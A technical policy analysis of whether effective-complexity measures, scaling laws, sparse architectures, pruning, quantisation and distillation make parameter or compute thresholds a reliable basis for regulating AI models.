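Li and colleagues proposed intrinsic dimension in 2018 as a measure of how many adjustable numbers a model needs in order to learn a particular task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied it to pretrained language models. The method freezes the D original parameters θ₀ and trains only a short list of d numbers, v, which a fixed random projection P spreads across the whole model:

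θ = θ₀ + P(v)

The researcher repeats the training with different values of d. The smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning is the intrinsic dimension, or d₉₀. It depends on both the task and the model.

RoBERTa-Large needed only about 207 numbers for the paraphrase test and 774 for a larger set of paired questions. Replacing 335 million with 207 in the classical bound reduces the permitted gap from about 300 to about 0.24, which is small enough to be informative. Aghajanyan and colleagues prove a bound of this form, but it covers only models trained through the projection.

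BERT-Base, a smaller and weaker model, needed 1,608 and 8,030 numbers for the same two tests. Across more than a dozen pretrained models, those with more parameters tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension also fell steadily as Aghajanyan and colleagues pre-trained RoBERTa-Base from scratch, and lower values were associated with higher accuracy. They argue that pre-training gives a model general features, so a better model needs less additional information to learn a new task. Intrinsic dimension therefore measures what a model still has to learn for a task, and a low value suggests that the model has already learned a great deal.

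The models in this comparison differed in training data and method as well as size, because training a controlled series would have cost too much. More recently, however, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, that larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best score. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems, and it reached 91% accuracy when they adjusted only 13 numbers. They acknowledge that some of the Qwen result may come from similar problems in the model's pre-training data.

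Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions, required an update 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the results of reinforcement learning. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Prasad, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider range when it kept the model (Gemma-3 4B) and the problems fixed and varied only how the training solutions were written. It counted the trainable numbers in low-rank adapters, which are small add-on matrices, instead of using random projections.

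| Form of the training solutions | Intrinsic dimension (millions) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 | 7% |
| Short explanation with eight irrelevant steps | 1,969 | 12% |
| Short explanation | 3.9 | 33% |
| Free explanation by a larger Gemma model | 2.1 | 42% |
| Short program, which a computer runs | 1.5 | 46% |

For one model and one set of problems, the highest intrinsic dimension is about 3,500 times the lowest. Across all 14 forms of solution, a lower intrinsic dimension predicted higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The measure is therefore a good guide to choosing training data, but its variation makes it a poor choice for a law that needs a fixed property of a model.

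Some researchers use the same name for an estimate of how many dimensions a model's internal representations actually occupy. These representations are the lists of numbers the model computes while reading a text. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found that the estimate was usually between 5 and 38, whatever the model's size, in models whose lists had 768 to 4,096 entries. Better-performing Llama models had lower values, though the paper describes the measure as only a weak proxy for generalisation. *Less is More* (2025) likewise found that drops in the average local dimension tend to come before gains in performance.

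### The local learning coefficient and description length

The measures based on curvature assume that the bottom of the valley is roughly bowl-shaped. In neural networks it often isn't. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with this by measuring volume. Take all the parameter settings near a trained model whose loss is within a small amount ε of its own, and ask how quickly their volume V shrinks as ε goes to zero:

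V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau and colleagues defined for individual trained models. (This λ is not one of the eigenvalues above.) The multiplicity m makes only a small correction. In a bowl with d directions, the width in each direction shrinks as √ε, so the volume shrinks as ε^(d/2) and λ equals d/2. A flat direction adds nothing to λ, and a direction where the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance adds a quarter.

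For the model y = abx, suppose the true rule is y = 2x. The good settings form a thin strip around the curve ab = 2, the strip's width shrinks like √ε, and λ is 1/2. Two independent parameters would have given 1, so the learning coefficient λ correctly counts a and b as one parameter. Now suppose the true rule is y = 0 and training has ended at a = b = 0. The loss there is proportional to a²b², and every second derivative is zero, so N_eff is zero, but the learning coefficient is still 1/2. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the learning coefficient also stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates. The curvatures, however, can change when a and b are rescaled, even if the model still computes the same function.

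Description length gives the coefficient a concrete meaning. A dataset can be transmitted by first sending a model and then sending the data in a code based on that model's predictions. A more complex model takes longer to specify. In the classical result, a bowl-shaped model with d parameters adds (d/2) log n to the message length for n data points. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) proves that for singular models there is a code that adds λ log n, apart from smaller terms. With a million data points, two independent parameters add about 20 bits, and the pair in y = abx adds about 10.

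This can be tested, because a model with a low coefficient should tolerate cruder rounding of its parameters. Urdshals and colleagues took Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points in training, and rounded the parameters to fewer and fewer levels until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of levels needed increased linearly with the model's estimated coefficient (R² of at least 0.98). This is weaker evidence than the R² suggests, because both quantities rise during training, and plotting the number of levels against the training step instead of the coefficient gives similar curves.

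Estimates of λ are unreliable. To estimate it, researchers randomly change the parameters, favouring values that have low loss and stay close to the trained model, then multiply the average rise in loss by a constant called the inverse temperature. The choice of constant shouldn't affect the estimate in theory, but it does in practice, and the theoretically recommended value is too small for stable results. Estimates for the Pythia models were in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues list these values as unrealistic and compare coefficients only between stages of one model's training, with the estimation settings held fixed.

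Ji and colleagues identify a more basic fault. Under standard settings, the random changes moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and altered the model's predictions, so the procedure no longer described the model's immediate neighbourhood. A restraint strong enough to prevent this produced a result that reflected only the restraint. They also show that for a bowl-shaped valley the estimate is exactly half of MacKay's count, with the same dependence on scale. The coefficient has a firmer theoretical basis than the older measures, but nobody can yet reliably compute it for a large language model.

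### How large a model anyone has measured

Most of these measurements were made on models much smaller than those that laws are concerned with. In the work that Ji and colleagues cite, the largest models to which the learning coefficient was applied are a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers during training) with 9 billion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost 180 times as many parameters as that reward model. The intrinsic-dimension experiments by Morris and colleagues included models of about 8 billion parameters. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) applied MacKay's sum to Fisher matrices from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters in five families, and had to use ten different values of the cut-off.

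Curvature-based measures have been applied to the largest models so far. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimated how curvature is distributed in open language models with up to 100 billion parameters. Effective dimensionality is calculated from this distribution, so model size alone may soon be no obstacle to measuring it. But the paper also found that a common shortcut, which ignores interactions between different blocks of the network, can produce errors as large as the quantity being estimated, so a regulator who accepted the shortcut could get a badly wrong number.

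### From complexity to danger

A higher value of an effective-complexity measure needn't mean a more capable model. Suppose a law covered models with an intrinsic dimension above 1,000 on the paraphrase test. It would cover BERT-Base (1,608) and BERT-Large (1,037) but exempt RoBERTa-Base (896) and RoBERTa-Large (207), although Aghajanyan and colleagues found that the RoBERTa models consistently did better.

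Regulating models with low values instead might work for intrinsic dimension, but not for all the measures, because a low value is better on some and worse on others.

| Measure | Direction that goes with a better model | What else changes the value |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensionality | Lower, among models that fit their training data closely | Cut-off z, data, choice of coordinates |
| Fisher effective dimension | No clear direction; random training data raise it | Number of data points |
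| Intrinsic dimension of a task | Lower | Task, target score, training method |
| Dimension of representations | Lower | Texts the model reads |
| Local learning coefficient | Higher later in pre-training | Data, inverse temperature |

Pre-training makes a language model more capable, but it lowered the intrinsic dimension of RoBERTa-Base and raised the learning coefficients of most Pythia models. It makes sense that the learning coefficient rises as a model absorbs more from its data and becomes more complex, and that intrinsic dimension falls as this knowledge makes new tasks easier to learn. A law that referred to "effective complexity" without naming a measure would therefore be ambiguous, because the two measures can move in opposite directions.

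Measured complexity also depends on the data used to measure it. If every input x used to measure y = abx is zero, neither parameter affects the output, and the measured complexity is zero. Similarly, the measurement could miss a language model's dangerous skill if none of the texts used require that skill. Including texts about virology, for example, would help, but someone would then have to decide which skills to look for, which is most of the work of designing a capability test. Urdshals and colleagues point out that, on ordinary text, a large share of a model's capacity may go to memorised passages unrelated to any dangerous skill.

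They also acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet explain the gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that it isn't strong enough to describe what a base model can do, as opposed to how well it compresses internet text. These are serious gaps for a regulator, because much of what makes a current model useful to an attacker comes from post-training.

The most promising way to connect one of these measures with danger would be to compute intrinsic dimension on a dangerous task. This would show how little training someone needs to turn a general model into, for example, a competent finder of software flaws. That is worth knowing, particularly for models whose weights anyone can download. But measuring it requires training the model repeatedly and testing the dangerous ability each time, so it can't save the work of testing. And given the gap between supervised and reinforcement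 learning, a more skilful attacker might need only a hundredth of the official figure for intrinsic dimension.

### Detecting changes during training

The case for these measures is strongest when they are used to track a single model over time rather than to compare models. A network may find a new internal solution to a problem while its overall loss falls smoothly, and a change in complexity might reveal this before anyone thinks to test for the new ability.

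Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect such changes. In this theory, an idealised Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly nL + λ log n, where n is the number of data points, L is the solution's loss and λ is its learning coefficient. Loss matters more as n grows, so the learner can switch from a simple solution to a complex one with lower loss. Suppose the complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than the simple one and a learning coefficient 100 higher. The learner then favours the simple solution up to about 117,000 data points and the complex one after that. Researchers have seen similar stages in networks trained by ordinary methods, but they don't have a full theory of why.

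*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, reports that Lau and colleagues found the coefficient can distinguish models with similar training losses. Earlier studies that Ji and colleagues cite found that changes in the coefficient during training marked stages of learning in small transformers.

Ji and colleagues ran the most demanding test so far. They chose a skill with a known solution, matching nested brackets, and identified the 26 of Pythia-1B's 144 components that carry it out by disabling parts of the model and checking how its predictions changed. They then followed the local geometry of every component through 154 saved stages of training. Changes in total curvature tracked changes in how much the model relied on a component, with a median correlation of 0.51. But most of that came from a trend shared across the whole model.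 Comparing a component's curvature with the typical reliance curve across all components, instead of its own, gave 0.50, so the measure is better at showing when the model is changing than which part is changing.

The count of determined directions, which is closest to what most people mean by effective complexity, did worse on the 26 components that perform the skill. Its correlation with changes in their importance was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew stronger along directions the data had already fixed, which raises total curvature but adds no directions to the count. A dangerous skill could strengthen in the same way. They studied only one model and one artificial task, and on brackets in natural text the match between geometry and importance at the end of training fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

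A developer might still find such a signal useful for deciding whether to run capability tests earlier than planned. The signal wouldn't need to be comparable between companies for that purpose, but measuring it would require access to the model's weights throughout training. It couldn't determine which developers a law covers, because it doesn't exist until training is under way.

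## Scaling experiments: how parameters, data and compute affect capability

Any two released models differ in size, data, design and training method, so comparing them doesn't show how much each factor contributes. In a scaling experiment, researchers train many models by the same method, varying only the number of parameters, the amount of data or the total compute, and usually compare them by their loss. These experiments give the clearest reason why a parameter threshold works badly and show several ways a compute threshold can fail.

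### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Their parameter counts exclude the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. Loss fell smoothly as parameters, data or compute grew, provided the other two weren't limiting it. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, while changing the ratio of width to depth at a fixed size made little difference. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should use about five times the parameters but less than twice the data.

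Developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same number. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts both models at only one or two tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute in three ways: from the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute, from models of different sizes trained at nine fixed compute budgets, and from a formula fitted to all the results. All three methods implied that parameters and data should grow in roughly equal proportion as compute increases, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

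To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher had taken. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and did better in 51 subjects. A threshold of 100 billion parameters would have covered Gopher but exempted Chinchilla. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, since Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and its larger dataset was more likely to contain some of the test questions.

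More training compute didn't always mean better performance either. The 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG took almost 50% more compute than Chinchilla by the 6ND formula, but Chinchilla did slightly better on four of the five tests for which Hoffmann and colleagues give comparable scores.

Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's group erred mainly in its learning-rate schedule, which controls how the size of each adjustment changes during training, but later work found other causes. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the gap to a parameter count that left out embeddings, which make up a large share of a very small model. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used more than 900 training runs to reproduce the Kaplan result and then correct its faults one at a time.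 Counting the compute of the last layer lowered the exponent from about 0.85 to 0.70, shortening the warm-up at the start of training lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the optimiser for each model size brought it to about 0.50, the Chinchilla value. Changing the learning-rate schedule as Hoffmann's group had suggested made little difference. Developers therefore built oversized models for two years partly because of a choice about which parameters to count, a choice that any law setting a parameter threshold must also make.

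### The fitted loss at 10^25 operations

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens.

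Suppose a developer uses exactly 10^25 operations, the European threshold. Choosing N fixes D, since D = C/6N. A model with 100 billion parameters trains on about 17 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.074 and its data penalty is 0.082, so its loss is 1.69 + 0.074 + 0.082, or about 1.85. The table compares it with models one-tenth and ten times its size. The last column uses corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024).

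| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 167 trillion | 17,000 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| 10^11 | 17 trillion | 170 | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| 10^12 | 1.7 trillion | 1.7 | 1.88 | 1.92 |

With the original constants, a hundredfold change in parameters shifts the loss by only 0.05, and the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token stays between 15% and 16%. Raising compute from 10^23 to 10^25 at a fixed size of 100 billion parameters lowers the loss from 2.06 to 1.85, a change about four times as large.

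A threshold of 500 billion parameters would therefore cover only the model in the last row, although the formula predicts that the 100-billion-parameter model is at least as good. A developer could stay below the threshold without losing capability. The threshold would also exclude a 100-billion-parameter model regardless of whether its training took 10^23 or 10^25 operations.

Small differences in loss can still matter, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. With the original constants, a model of the best size for its compute has a loss of 1.91 at 10^24 operations, 1.85 at 10^25 and 1.80 at 10^26. The 10-billion-parameter model in the table is only as good as a model of the best size trained with a sixth of the compute, or a thirtieth with the corrected constants. So a developer can't keep shrinking a model and make up for it with data. Under the original formula, a 10-billion-parameter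 model has a loss of at least 1.85 even with unlimited data. A very low parameter threshold could in principle exclude models too small to be dangerous, but better designs and data keep lowering the size at which a model can be dangerous.

Besiroglu and colleagues obtained their constants by reconstructing 240 of the data points from a published graph. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded one exponent too coarsely. The confidence intervals were also far too narrow, since intervals that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's scale, while the corrected one gives about 20, in line with the other two methods.

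The first and last rows of the table also depend on an assumption that seems to be wrong. The formula adds the two penalties, which assumes that the value of more data doesn't depend on the size of the model. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that it does, and that the formula can be off by several percent when size and data are badly out of balance. An error of 3% would be as large as the whole spread in the original column. The example also extrapolates far beyond the largest of the nine compute budgets, which was 3 × 10^21 operations. The example is good evidence that parameter count matters little over a wide range, but it is not good evidence for the exact ranking of the three models.

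### Mixture-of-experts models and effective parameters

The Chinchilla formula is for dense models, in which one number describes both how much the model stores and how much arithmetic each token needs. A mixture-of-experts model separates the two. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, tried to combine them again in an "effective parameter count", the size of the dense model that would have the same loss. They trained 168 models with up to 512 experts per routed layer and fitted

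log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

where N is the number of active parameters and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that its effect levels off. Their effective count is the N that gives the same loss with a single expert. For the best of their three routing methods, a model with 5 million active parameters and 128 experts has an effective count of about 52 million, a tenfold gain. With 1 billion active parameters, the effective count is about 3.8 billion, less than a fourfold gain. The gain shrinks because c is positive, and the fit implies that it disappears at around 900 billion active parameters.

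Such an effective parameter count has not held up, which makes it a poor basis for a law. Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens and warn that their values are valid only at that length. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted the amount of data to the compute budget in more than 300 models and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, the opposite of the earlier trend. An effective parameter count fitted in 2022 would have been badly wrong for the large models that a law is meant to cover.

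Tian and colleagues also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. The total count therefore overstates the model's dense-equivalent size almost threefold, and the active count understates it sevenfold. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) likewise found that loss varies widely among models with similar total parameters.

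Measuring training compute also misses part of the gain, because the mixture-of-experts model needed only a seventh as much as the dense model. If the same ratio held at the frontier, a model trained with 1.4 × 10^25 operations could match a dense one at California's threshold of 10^26. Developers of leading models have already mostly switched from dense to mixture-of-experts models, but they can still make their models sparser by using a smaller share of the parameters for each token. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) found in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* that, at a fixed number of operations, the fitted loss kept falling as models became sparser, up to the sparsest setting in their data, where 98.5% of the parameters were inactive. About 94% are inactive in DeepSeek-V3 and about 97% in V4-Pro.

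Hardware stops developers from going further. Extra experts need memory, and chips lose time sending data to one another. On the small cluster Sarkar and colleagues used as an example, designs with more than 96% inactive parameters couldn't complete the required operations in the available time. A FLOP threshold doesn't measure memory use or communication time, so two developers using the same chips for the same number of days can report quite different totals.

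A sparser model isn't always as capable as a denser one with the same loss, though. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that loss predicted scores on language understanding and world knowledge equally well at every level of sparsity, but that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss. They suspect that sparser models do too little computation per token. Letting models write out their reasoning helped the sparser ones more than the dense ones.

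Developers can also gain effective parameters by running the same layers several times. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, compared a looped model with 1.3 billion total parameters and an ordinary one with 2.9 billion. With the same training compute, the two performed equally well on reasoning tests. Looping would let a developer halve the parameter count without losing this ability, but the model would need more computation per answer. Looping doesn't lower a regulator's estimate of training compute, provided the regulator counts a parameter each time the model uses it. If N in the 6ND formula is only the number of stored parameters, the formula underestimates a looped model's training compute.

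### Small models trained on far more data

The Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter minimizes the compute needed to reach a given loss, but developers also have to pay to run the model. Inference takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters, so a smaller model saves money on every answer. Most developers now train on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. DeepSeek-V3 used 400 training tokens per active parameter, and V4.1-Flash used about 2,800.

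Under the corrected formula, the best dense model that can be trained with 10^24 operations has about 96 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion training tokens. A model half that size can reach the same loss with 4.4 trillion tokens, which raises training compute by about 26%. The smaller model uses 96 billion fewer operations per token it processes, so the developer recovers the extra training compute after about 2.7 trillion tokens of use. A model a quarter of the original size would need four and a half times the original training compute to reach the same loss.

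A developer who trains a small model for longer gains capability without getting closer to a parameter threshold. But this approach uses more compute to reach the same capability, so a compute threshold is more likely to include the model unnecessarily than to miss it, which is the safer error for a first filter.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

The scaling laws so far describe pre-training. The gains from reinforcement learning don't show up reliably in the loss on ordinary text, so the Chinchilla formula can't predict them.

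The early reasoning models needed little compute for this stage. In 2025, DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 cost about $294,000, roughly a twentieth of what it had reported for V3. R1 was much better at mathematics and programming, but if compute rose in the same proportion as cost, the total went from about 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^24 operations, still far below the European threshold. The Qwen experiment by Morris and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning adjusted only 13 numbers, suggests that this stage can need so little compute partly because much of the ability may already be present in the base model, and the rewards teach the model to use it.

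Developers have since put more compute into this stage, so how they count it matters. The model first writes an answer, at about 2N operations per token, and then learns from it, at about 6N. The total is 8N per token if the developer trains on every answer once. By this estimate, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would have to write about 11 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning took as much compute as pre-training. But a developer may have the model write ten answers and train only on the best one. Each token used for training then takes 26N operations, 20N of them for writing. A developer that counts the writing would report more than four times as much compute for the same work as one that leaves it out.

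### Trading training compute for inference compute

A model can also do better if it uses more computation when it answers, either by reasoning at greater length or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of producing a working solution, and a program can check the results. Fifty attempts then give a 92% chance of at least one success. Making many attempts works well for finding software flaws, because a computer can test whether an attack succeeds, but less well for designing a biological weapon, where checking an answer may require a laboratory.

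The extra computation for a single important task is small compared with training. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could write a billion tokens on one problem with about 7 × 10^19 operations, less than 1/40,000 of its training compute. An attacker with one valuable target could easily use this much computation, even though a company serving millions of users could not do so for every question.

How much training compute this can replace is less certain. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 with repeated attempts and longer reasoning, but gives no measurement to support the hundredfold figure. In DeepSeek's comparison of its two V4 models, longer thinking made up for only a fourfold gap in training compute, and only on some tasks. Returns probably diminish as well. In the experiments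 by Chen and colleagues, the first few extra passes through a looped model lowered the loss sharply, but later ones added little.

Even a factor of four matters for a threshold. If users pay for more inference, some models trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations may already have some of the capabilities that worry a regulator in models trained with 10^26. The regulator could set a lower threshold to allow for this, and evaluators could test models with as much inference compute as a determined attacker might use. Ansari still considers training-compute thresholds useful for selecting models to examine.

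### From loss to particular abilities

Regulators care about abilities such as breaking into a network, but scaling laws predict only a model's average error in predicting text. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked almost entirely but which appeared quite suddenly in larger ones. If dangerous abilities emerge in this way, tests on smaller models may give no warning.

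Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the task in about 1% of attempts. At 90% per step it completes 12%, at 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. The model improves steadily at each step, but its score on the whole task stays near zero and then rises sharply. With a test that gives partial credit, researchers might have anticipated the improvement.

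This is a good reason to measure the separate steps of a dangerous task, but it isn't entirely reassuring. A real attack can also be all-or-nothing. An intruder who completes 18 of 20 steps may get nothing, so the danger can rise suddenly even though the underlying skill improves smoothly. A human expert who can repair the failed steps makes the rise more gradual, but also allows a weaker model to be dangerous.

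Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that this casts doubt on any fixed compute threshold. The objection is strongest against a claim that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, because the loss predicted by scaling laws falls smoothly past both numbers. It is weaker against a threshold used as a first filter, which only has to include the models most worth testing. But even a filter needs regular adjustment as methods improve. Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year.

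## Compression and reuse experiments: how far each number can fall while capability stays

The scaling experiments compare models trained from scratch, but a developer can also shrink a finished model or use it to train another with less compute. If a measure falls far while test scores hold steady, a threshold on that measure will miss models as capable as the ones it covers, whether or not the developer meant to avoid the threshold.

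### Removing parameters

Pruning deletes part of a trained network. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the language model developer Cohere, cites research in which deleting a large share of a network's weights did not hurt performance. Mixture-of-experts models are especially easy to prune, because a developer can delete whole experts.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, pruned experts from models with between 21 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They ran sample text through each model and measured how much each expert added to its layer's output on the tokens it processed. They then deleted the quarter or half of the experts in each layer that added least, without retraining the model afterwards. The table gives their results for the two largest models. The pruned totals are estimated from the difference between each model's total and active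 parameter counts, which is the size of the experts not used on a given token.

| Model | Experts removed | Total parameters | Writing code | Fixing real bugs | Using tools | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | None | 480 billion | 63.6% | 54.0% | 69.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Half | 246 billion | 61.9% | 52.2% | 67.4% | 69.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | None | 1,026 billion | 63.1% | 55.4% | 66.6% | 78.0% |
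| Kimi-K2 | Half | 519 billion | 62.4% | 57.6% | 56.4% | 64.3% |

Both models lost about half their parameters and kept nearly all their skill at programming. (Kimi-K2's gain on bug fixing is probably noise.) Other abilities declined more. Kimi-K2 lost 14 points on multiple-choice questions, and its score for using tools over several turns fell from 35.5% to 16.4%. A pruned model might stay good at finding software flaws while losing some of the broad knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. This is a guess from the scores, since Lasby and colleagues didn't test any dangerous abilities.

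The losses also depend heavily on how the developer chooses which experts to delete. When Lasby and colleagues deleted the half of Qwen3-Coder's experts that the model used least often, it could no longer fix any of the bugs in the test. When they used general web text instead of code to choose which experts to delete, the coding scores of several models fell sharply, in some cases to zero.

Compressed models can also score alike on standard benchmarks but differ widely on specific tasks. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, compared the same pruning method with one that merges experts, using five tasks from a web-hosting company's daily work. With a quarter of the experts removed from Qwen3-30B, the two methods scored within a point of each other on standard benchmarks. On the company's text-generation tasks, however, the pruned model kept 93.6% of the original quality,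 while the merged model kept only 62.5%. A regulator who wants to know whether a smaller model is still dangerous therefore has to test it on the dangerous task itself.

Pruning experts halves the total parameter count but barely changes the active count, because the model still sends each token to the same number of experts. It doesn't change the compute already used for training. A developer who wants a low active count has to choose a sparser design before training, as Tian and colleagues did, and accept more total parameters.

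A law could deal with pruning by assigning every compressed model the parameter count of the original. The European guidelines already apply a similar rule to smaller variants in their criteria for general-purpose models. This rule would not affect a developer who trains an efficient small model from the start, and it would be hard to apply when a third party prunes a model that anyone can download.

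### Storing parameters in fewer bits

Quantisation rounds each parameter so that it takes up less memory, but it doesn't change the parameter count. At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi-K2 would need about 2,050 gigabytes. Lasby and colleagues used a version with 4-bit weights, which needs about 510 gigabytes, and removing half the experts brings that down to about 260. The pruned model therefore needs about an eighth of the 16-bit memory but still has half the parameters. Lasby and colleagues did not compare the 4-bit version with the original, so their scores don't show how much the rounding reduced capability.

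Theory suggests a limit to how far parameters can be rounded. Urdshals and colleagues argue that keeping the rise in loss within a small ε takes roughly (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter, where λ is the local learning coefficient and d is the number of parameters. Their experiments with Pythia models support this, but they allow loss to rise by 0.5, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 40%. The experiments therefore don't show how far a developer can round a model without harming it.

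Quantisation does not change a model's parameter count or training compute, so it cannot bring the model under a threshold set in either. It would defeat a threshold in gigabytes unless the law fixed the number of bits per parameter. It also makes a large model easier to copy and run on modest equipment, which can increase the danger without changing any of the numbers used in current law.

### Distillation and other reuse

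Training compute is harder to reduce after training, but a developer can train a new model with less compute by using an old one. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reproduces data in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. At that rate, a student trained with 4 × 10^24 operations could match an ordinary model at the European threshold of 10^25.

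They recommend that regulators assume a larger saving, up to tenfold. The evidence for that figure is mixed. Some of their examples are student models much smaller than their teachers, such as TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than BERT. But a smaller student hasn't necessarily kept the teacher's abilities, and its size doesn't determine its training compute. Other examples are reinforcement-learning agents that matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. The 60% saving is more relevant because it comes from comparing language models at equal performance.

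Distillation also saves less compute than it appears to, because someone has to train the teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that distillation beats ordinary training when a teacher already exists or will serve many students, and then only up to a level of compute that grows with the student's size. For a developer who needs one student and has no teacher, ordinary training works better.

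The student's official compute total depends on how much of the teacher's compute the law counts. For example, a teacher with 100 billion parameters might train on 15 trillion tokens, and a student with 10 billion parameters might then learn from it over 10 trillion tokens.

| What the law counts | Student's total |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 10^23 |
| Also running the teacher to produce its outputs | 2.6 × 10^24 |
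| Also training the teacher | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The European rule on synthetic data probably covers the second row, while California has no such rule. No law in force clearly requires including the third row, and New York has dropped the clause that covered some distilled models.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a law could either cover any student whose teacher is above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for models that reuse others, to 10^24 operations in the European Union and 10^25 in the United States. The first rule would cover dangerous students, but also a tiny phone model that learned from a frontier teacher. The tenfold reduction rests on the weak evidence above. If the teacher's compute is instead added to the student's, as in the third row, the student exceeds the European threshold even though its more capable teacher, at 9 × 10^24 operations, does not. All these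 rules also depend on knowing who the teacher was. A developer may train on another company's outputs without knowing how much compute that company used, or may collect text from the web without realising that a model wrote it.

Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a company that trains a teacher model with more than 10^25 operations, never sells or uses it in the European Union, and sells a student model that is nearly as capable but falls below the threshold. Harned, writing for the law firm Fenwick, thinks this may fail because Article 51 also lets regulators classify a model by its benchmark results. In California, a developer's duties begin with any training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations, so keeping such a teacher private wouldn't avoid them. The student might still escape the duties attached to releasing a frontier model.

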